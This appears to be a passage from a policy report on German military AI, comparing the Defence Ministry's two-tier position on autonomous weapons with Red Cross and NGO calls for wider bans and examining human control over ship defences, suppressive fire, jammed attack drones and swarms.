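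The BMVg therefore requires its risk managers to count the risks of not using AI as well, such as inferiority to an enemy, capabilities lost because of staff shortages, and human mistakes and slow reactions. The ministry treats prohibitions as a last resort and wants rules that enable responsible use without substantially restricting or delaying it. It also expects opponents to give autonomous systems more authority over attacks, which would make the battlefield more dangerous for German soldiers.

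The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU, wants the Bundeswehr to move even faster. In *More AI for Defence and Resilience*, which draws on an autumn 2025 workshop of more than 50 experts, Beitzinger, Gehringer and Spreen argue that only AI can repel AI-supported attacks, and that "in war, there is no second winner". They call for a change of mindset in the ministry and the forces, different planning and procurement, and closer cooperation with start-ups. Their areas for action include defensive and offensive autonomous systems. They add that humans must bear responsibility for AI missions.

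The argument is convincing as a case for buying AI, but much less convincing as a case for removing human approval. An army can use AI to find a hundred targets in an hour and still have officers approve each one. Those approvals take time, and the delay is decisive against incoming missiles. For a drone looking for parked trucks behind the front, an extra minute often won't matter. Jamming is a better argument there, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval. Neither argument shows that the Bundeswehr needs to remove human approval for every weapon.

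### Voluntary commitments and who checks them

Germany has also endorsed several non-binding international texts. In its AI Concept, the BMVg presents work on these texts as a way to shape common standards. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits in 2023. At the first summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration, which it revised with other governments by November of that year.

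| Text | What it asks of states | Germany's endorsement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Develop national strategies and principles for military AI; keep humans responsible | 2023 | Limits on particular weapons |
| US Political Declaration, revised version of November 2023 | Legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training, testing throughout a system's life, ability to deactivate it | 2023 | A required level of human control; a sentence in the February draft on human control over nuclear weapons |
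| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Legal reviews, risk assessments and human involvement; human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons | 2024 | A ban on any autonomous weapon |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information on national oversight where security allows | 2026 | Binding limits and outside inspection |

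These texts have a clear advantage over the Geneva talks because they apply to software like Lavender, which a protocol on autonomous weapons would not cover. Governments can also endorse them without waiting for a consensus that includes Russia.

Nobody checks compliance, and no text provides for inspections or penalties. States that endorse the US declaration promise to release "appropriate" information about how they implement it, but they decide for themselves what is appropriate. The Bundeswehr would take most of the measures anyway, such as training operators and testing equipment. The AI Concept matters more for Germany because a superior can order staff to follow it.

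Germany accepts a narrow ban in Geneva partly to keep military powers such as the United States and China involved. The REAIM summits also cast doubt on whether modest texts have that effect. Both countries endorsed the 2023 call, but China did not endorse the 2024 blueprint. In 2026 neither country was among the 35 governments, out of 85 attending, that supported the new text, although it was not binding.

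### Ethics in the design of a combat aircraft

The most ambitious German attempt to build responsibility into a weapon's design concerned FCAS, a planned system combining a new fighter, armed and unarmed drones and a shared data network. In 2019 the manufacturer Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a research institute that works for the Defence Ministry, set up the AG Technikverantwortung, a working group on the responsible use of new technologies. It brought together engineers, officials from the Defence Ministry and the Foreign Office, academics, think-tank researchers and people from the churches. The group discussed the system while much of it was still being planned, and published minutes of its meetings.

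Its method was to turn legal and ethical principles into technical requirements. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by Airbus staff, did this with a list of questions that an EU expert group had written for civilian AI. The list covers human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social effects and accountability. The white paper treated it as a usable starting point that needed adapting for defence. The functions considered included mission planning, flight control, target recognition, cyber defence and pilot training. These differ greatly in ethical weight, since an error in target recognition could kill someone, while an error in a training program is unlikely to.

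Such questions can improve target recognition, for example. A drone flies ahead of the fighter, its software marks an object as an air-defence launcher, and the crew sees the result on a screen. The oversight questions are whether users might rely on the software too much and whether they can stop it. One remedy is to show the crew the image and the software's confidence as well as the label. For robustness, developers have to consider unfamiliar data and deliberate deception, such as a decoy launcher. Accountability requires records that someone else can audit later. Engineers can build all of this in early, whereas adding it to a finished aircraft would be expensive.

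Yet the list is a tool for self-assessment. It sets no limit on false launchers and does not require the crew to approve the attack. A developer could answer every question carefully and still build a drone that attacks on its own.

This strengthens the obvious objection that Airbus helped run a group examining a product it hoped to sell. Such a group is unlikely to conclude that nobody should build the product, and its existence makes the programme look more responsible. The organisers replied that ethical requirements remain slogans unless the engineers who design the system take part, and that the outside members were free to disagree. This is a good defence of the group as a design workshop, but the group was not an independent supervisor and had no power to stop or change anything.

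Its influence on later policy is hard to see. In the ethics chapter of the AI Concept, the BMVg refers readers to a research hub at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg and does not mention the FCAS group. By then the aircraft was in doubt. Airbus and its French partner Dassault had been fighting over who would lead the fighter's development. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly questioned whether Germany needed the same aircraft as France, which wants one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. The group's questions about target recognition matter most for the FCAS drones and data network, which do not depend on a common fighter.

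## The case for a wider ban, and how much human control is enough

Critics of German policy think some weapons should be illegal even if they work as designed, so better target recognition would not satisfy them. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and a ban on those that target people. Under its proposal, a drone that attacks only tanks would remain legal, with limits on where, how long and in what situations it may operate, and with people able to supervise it and step in.

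Human rights groups want a treaty too. Four days before the Review Conference opened in November, they warned in Human Rights Watch's *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026) that without firm action civilians would remain defenceless against fast-moving military technology. Stop Killer Robots also demands a binding text. During the conference, the ICRC warned in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now if they want to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

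Germany and the Red Cross each have a plan called the "two-tier approach", so people can endorse the approach and still disagree about which drones to outlaw. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper the Bundestag's research service wrote for a member of parliament, describes a version that bans unpredictable weapons and those aimed directly at people. Its footnotes cite the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, not France and Germany.

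### Dignity, surrender and responsibility

In *Maschine am Abzug*, Lena Rohrbach makes the moral argument that letting a machine decide whether to kill a person violates that person's dignity. This argument has particular force in Germany, where the constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because the state would have treated the passengers as mere objects. But the ruling covered situations short of war, so it does not settle how the Bundeswehr may fight enemy soldiers.

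Taken alone, the dignity argument rules out too much. If a machine may not decide whether a person lives or dies, it may not target a truck with a driver in it either, yet the Red Cross would allow some autonomous attacks on vehicles. The argument could also rule out artillery, which kills people the gunner never sees.

A more practical argument fits the Red Cross's ban better. An enemy tank is almost always a lawful target, but soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or are badly wounded. A weapon that targets people would have to recognise this from their posture and gestures. Rohrbach points to studies in which emotion-recognition software rated Black people as more aggressive than white people, and to the higher error rates of facial recognition for women and people of colour. Drones rarely see faces clearly, so these results are weak evidence of how often a weapon would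 make mistakes. But they show that software can systematically misjudge people's intentions, and on a battlefield the pattern may go unnoticed.

International lawyers also worry that if an autonomous weapon unlawfully harms civilians, it may be unclear who is accountable, according to a chapter on AI and *Innere Führung* published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS). The German principle that responsibility never passes to a machine is meant to prevent this. It works well if a commander was reckless, but less well if everyone followed the rules and the software still failed.

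Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, examines the subject under international and constitutional law. He considers fundamental questions about AI in weapons unresolved and wants a more precise account of "relevant human control", the central term in the debate. He concludes that Germany should work hard for international regulation. The government often answers concerns by promising to obey the law, but that promise means less where the law is unclear.

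### What the German ban leaves out

The critics all argue that Germany's first tier bans almost nothing anyone would build. A drone that searches a trench for soldiers would break the Red Cross's proposed rule but would be legal under the German one as long as a commander had launched it. The word "lethal", which Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues criticised in 2022, leaves another gap. A weapon designed to wreck a waterworks' pumps is not obviously lethal, although people could die for lack of clean water.

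In April 2026 the Bundesregierung restated its two-tier position and called modern weapons such as AI-supported loitering munitions essential to NATO's deterrence. This suggests a reply to calls for a wider ban, namely that the ban can spare useful weapons because the rules in the second tier are supposed to make them safe. The argument is coherent, but internationally the second tier is still a draft. If it ends up as a political declaration, the narrow ban will have to do more than Germany designed it to do.

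Supporters of the German approach could add that nobody can verify a ban on targeting people, because a software update might turn a drone that hunts tanks into one that hunts soldiers. This serious problem also affects the German plan, since limits on a drone's search area and flight time are software settings too.

The European Union already applies a stricter rule to its own defence funding. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues report that the European Defence Fund does not pay for developing lethal autonomous weapons unless people can have meaningful control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. The rule does not bind the Bundeswehr when it buys weapons with national money, but it shows that EU governments can agree on a special rule for attacks on people and that weapons programmes can operate under one.

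### Whether control requires interaction

Even a wider ban would leave many autonomous weapons legal, so states would still have to decide what people must do while such a weapon is operating. The Defence Ministry's answer is that control does not always require interaction. The Deutscher Bundestag's researchers had to examine when a person's part in the decision to use a weapon gives that person effective and legally sufficient control. They list five criteria:

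- information about the system and an understanding of it
- predictability
- monitoring and the possibility of stepping in
- effective means of intervention
- attribution of responsibility

The BMVg's nine conditions cover understanding, predictability and responsibility well. They cover monitoring less fully, mentioning only observation of the weapon's reliability, and they omit intervention. Hoffberger-Pippan's research panel had also treated intervention as central to human control, which it defined as "situational understanding and options of intervention during attack". So the ministry and its critics largely agree on what should happen before launch, but disagree on whether somebody must be able to stop the weapon afterwards.

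The researchers accept that people can weigh some legal questions in advance. They see legal and ethical concerns when a machine makes a decision that a person has to make in the specific situation. This suggests a practical test, which is to ask how much can change between the last human decision and the impact, and whether anyone would notice.

Human control is weaker when people trust machines too much. Rohrbach describes "automation bias", the well-documented tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, which grows under time pressure. According to the reports she cites, Israeli soldiers who checked Lavender's proposed targets regularly verified only that the person was male. This doesn't justify removing human approval, because an officer who checks badly can be given more time, better images and fewer targets.

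### Three cases

The ministry described two of the cases to Eckert in September 2026. It said that a ship's defences could fight incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves after a human release, and that suppressive fire to rescue isolated soldiers could also take place without further human interaction. The third case is an attack drone that loses its data link. In the table, "stated" marks what the ministry has written or told Eckert, and "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from the wording of a proposal.

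| Case | German first tier | AI Concept and ministry | Red Cross's two bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defences fire by themselves after human release | Outside the ban, because people release the system within a chain of command (inferred) | Permissible; less interaction may be necessary at sea (stated) | Outside the bans for missiles and drones if the effects are predictable; crewed boats are a harder case (inferred) |
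| Suppressive fire to rescue isolated soldiers | Outside the ban for the same reason (inferred) | Possible without further interaction (stated); a town may call for more of it (inferred) | Inside the ban if the weapon picks out people; probably outside if soldiers choose the positions (inferred) |
| Attack drone loses its data link | Outside the ban if a commander launched it with a mission (inferred) | Permissible if people fixed the target types, area and duration and met the other conditions (inferred) | Inside a ban if it hunts people or its effects are unpredictable; otherwise subject to limits (inferred) |

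The German ban does not apply to any of the three cases, so the distinction between a defensible use and a reckless one has to come from the AI Concept.

### The ship

A ship defending itself against missiles and drones is the easy case. The crew may have only seconds to react, nobody is on board the target, and few civilians are usually nearby. Rohrbach herself counts missile defence among the low-risk uses that can protect civilians. The dignity objection, as the KAS chapter puts it, concerns decisions over life and death beyond self-defence, so it hardly applies here. Fersen is stricter than other German critics and wants the military chain of force exclusively in human hands. Read literally, this would forbid a defence that most other critics accept.

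The attack boats differ from missiles because they have crews and are much slower. A boat at 40 knots needs about eight minutes to cover ten kilometres, which is normally enough time for an officer to assess the situation and decide whether to fire. Fishing boats and boats full of refugees can also behave oddly near a warship. If several armed boats attack together at close range, the officer has less time and the case for automatic fire is stronger.

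A captain could therefore let the system fire at missiles automatically but require human approval for firing at boats until an attack is under way. The ministry's example puts all three types of target under a single release and does not require the captain to separate them, although the AI Concept does not prevent a captain from doing so.

### Suppressive fire

Soldiers use suppressive fire to keep an enemy from moving or shooting back, whether or not they hit anyone. Eckert calls this the more contentious of the two examples, and he is right, because people occupy the positions under fire.

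The ministry's example could describe two kinds of weapon, depending on who chooses the positions to fire at. In the first, a soldier marks a machine-gun nest and a remote weapon keeps firing at it while a rescue team moves in. Because a person has picked the target, the weapon might not even count as autonomous under the exclusion discussed in Geneva. In the second, the weapon searches a treeline for muzzle flashes or human shapes and selects where to shoot. It is then selecting people as targets, which the Red Cross would ban.

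The ministry's definition of LAWS would probably cover neither. It includes only weapons meant primarily to use lethal force, and the ministry could argue that suppressive fire is meant to pin the enemy down.

There is a strong reason to automate weapons during a rescue, because a machine can replace a gunner who would otherwise have to expose himself to fire. But this justifies a remote-controlled weapon more than one that selects its own targets. A rescue usually lasts longer than a missile attack, and the soldiers in trouble may be close to enemy positions or moving, so someone has to update the weapon when their position changes.

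Human gunners may also fail to see through smoke that an enemy wants to surrender, and may keep firing. But another soldier can order them to stop, whereas stopping an automatic weapon requires a working link or someone close enough to switch it off. A reasonable minimum would be that a person chooses the positions and can end the fire. If the ministry intends to require less control than that, it should explain why a rescue needs it.

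### The drone without a link

Armed drones are the most pressing case because the Bundeswehr is buying them. In March 2026, AfD deputies submitted questions to the federal government (Drucksache 21/4716) about the newly announced purchase of loitering munitions. They called the purchase remarkable, noting that earlier coalitions had struggled for almost two decades to give the forces armed drones. The deputies named two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence, as makers whose AI the forces were testing or might use.

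Helsing says its HX-2 attack drone has a range of up to 100 kilometres and can search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data link. It also promises that a human stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions, meaning a person approves them or can stop them. If the link is lost, the company can keep this promise only if people made the critical decisions beforehand or the drone breaks off the attack.

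The idea of a drone that keeps flying under jamming is at least as old as *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine*, in which the AfD deputies Benkstein, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) asked the government about a Helsing drone for Ukraine. By their account, the drone would get its information from software instead of radio or GPS. They were describing a planned delivery, so their account is not evidence of how well the drone works.

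The operator's decisions before the link failed make a large difference. If the operator had approved a particular rocket launcher and the drone was already diving at it, finishing the attack resembles the last seconds of a guided missile's flight. If the operator had set only an area and a type of vehicle, the drone still has to find and identify a target. At 180 kilometres an hour, it can fly 30 kilometres in ten minutes and may then be over a village the operator never looked at.

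The Bundestag's researchers treat the loss of the link between operator and weapon as a special case. Once the link fails, nobody can meet their criteria of monitoring and intervention, so human control then depends on predictability and the quality of the decision at launch. That may be enough for a few minutes on an open road behind the front that is known to carry only military traffic, but it is hard to see how it could be enough in a town.

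Engineers can programme a drone that loses contact to return, crash in an empty field, finish an approved attack or continue to search. The Bundeswehr could require it to break off unless a person had already approved the target, and allow exceptions for areas without civilians. This rule would prevent some successful attacks where the enemy jams communications well. The AI Concept allows such a rule, but its conditions for human control do not require one.

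### Swarms

Swarms also make the number of decisions a problem. If one operator has to approve fifty targets and takes 20 seconds for each, the last drone waits almost 17 minutes for approval. The operator could approve a group of targets at once, but drones that divide the targets among themselves are harder to predict than a single drone.

The AfD deputies assumed that significant human control is impossible with large swarms. They were worried about military effectiveness and asked how the government would protect it. The government saw no such danger and gave its usual assurance that the Bundeswehr uses AI within the law. It did not say whether people can control a swarm. It did not have to accept the deputies' premise, but rejecting it would have meant explaining how the control works.

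### What Germans think

Most Germans seem to want both human control and the protection that autonomy offers. *Die Einschläge kommen näher* (Masuhr and Schaal, 2026) reports a survey conducted for the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies (GIDS), a Bundeswehr think tank in Hamburg, and for a research centre at the Bundeswehr's university there. The polling company Civey questioned 2,500 adults across Germany online between August and December 2025, with a statistical error of 2.5 percentage points.

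Of those questioned, 87 per cent wanted people to keep control over AI systems. But 76 per cent agreed that protecting soldiers' lives should take priority over concerns about autonomous systems, and 4 per cent disagreed. About a quarter wanted Germany to ban AI in weapons altogether, while just over half thought it important for Germany to have its own military AI.

Support was much lower for autonomous weapons as such, which 41 per cent rejected and 27 per cent favoured. When the question mentioned machines making lethal decisions, opposition was about ten points higher and support about ten points lower. The original question gave "drones" as an example, and many drones are remote-controlled, so some respondents may have been judging those instead of autonomous weapons.

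The critics can cite the 87 per cent and the ministry can cite the 76, but the survey doesn't resolve their dispute. Masuhr and Schaal point out that people can understand "human control" in different ways. Someone who wants it may have in mind an officer who approves every target or a captain who releases the ship's defences once. The survey also asked only about protecting German soldiers. The two researchers want later studies to include civilians, whose safety is the main reason for the critics' demands.
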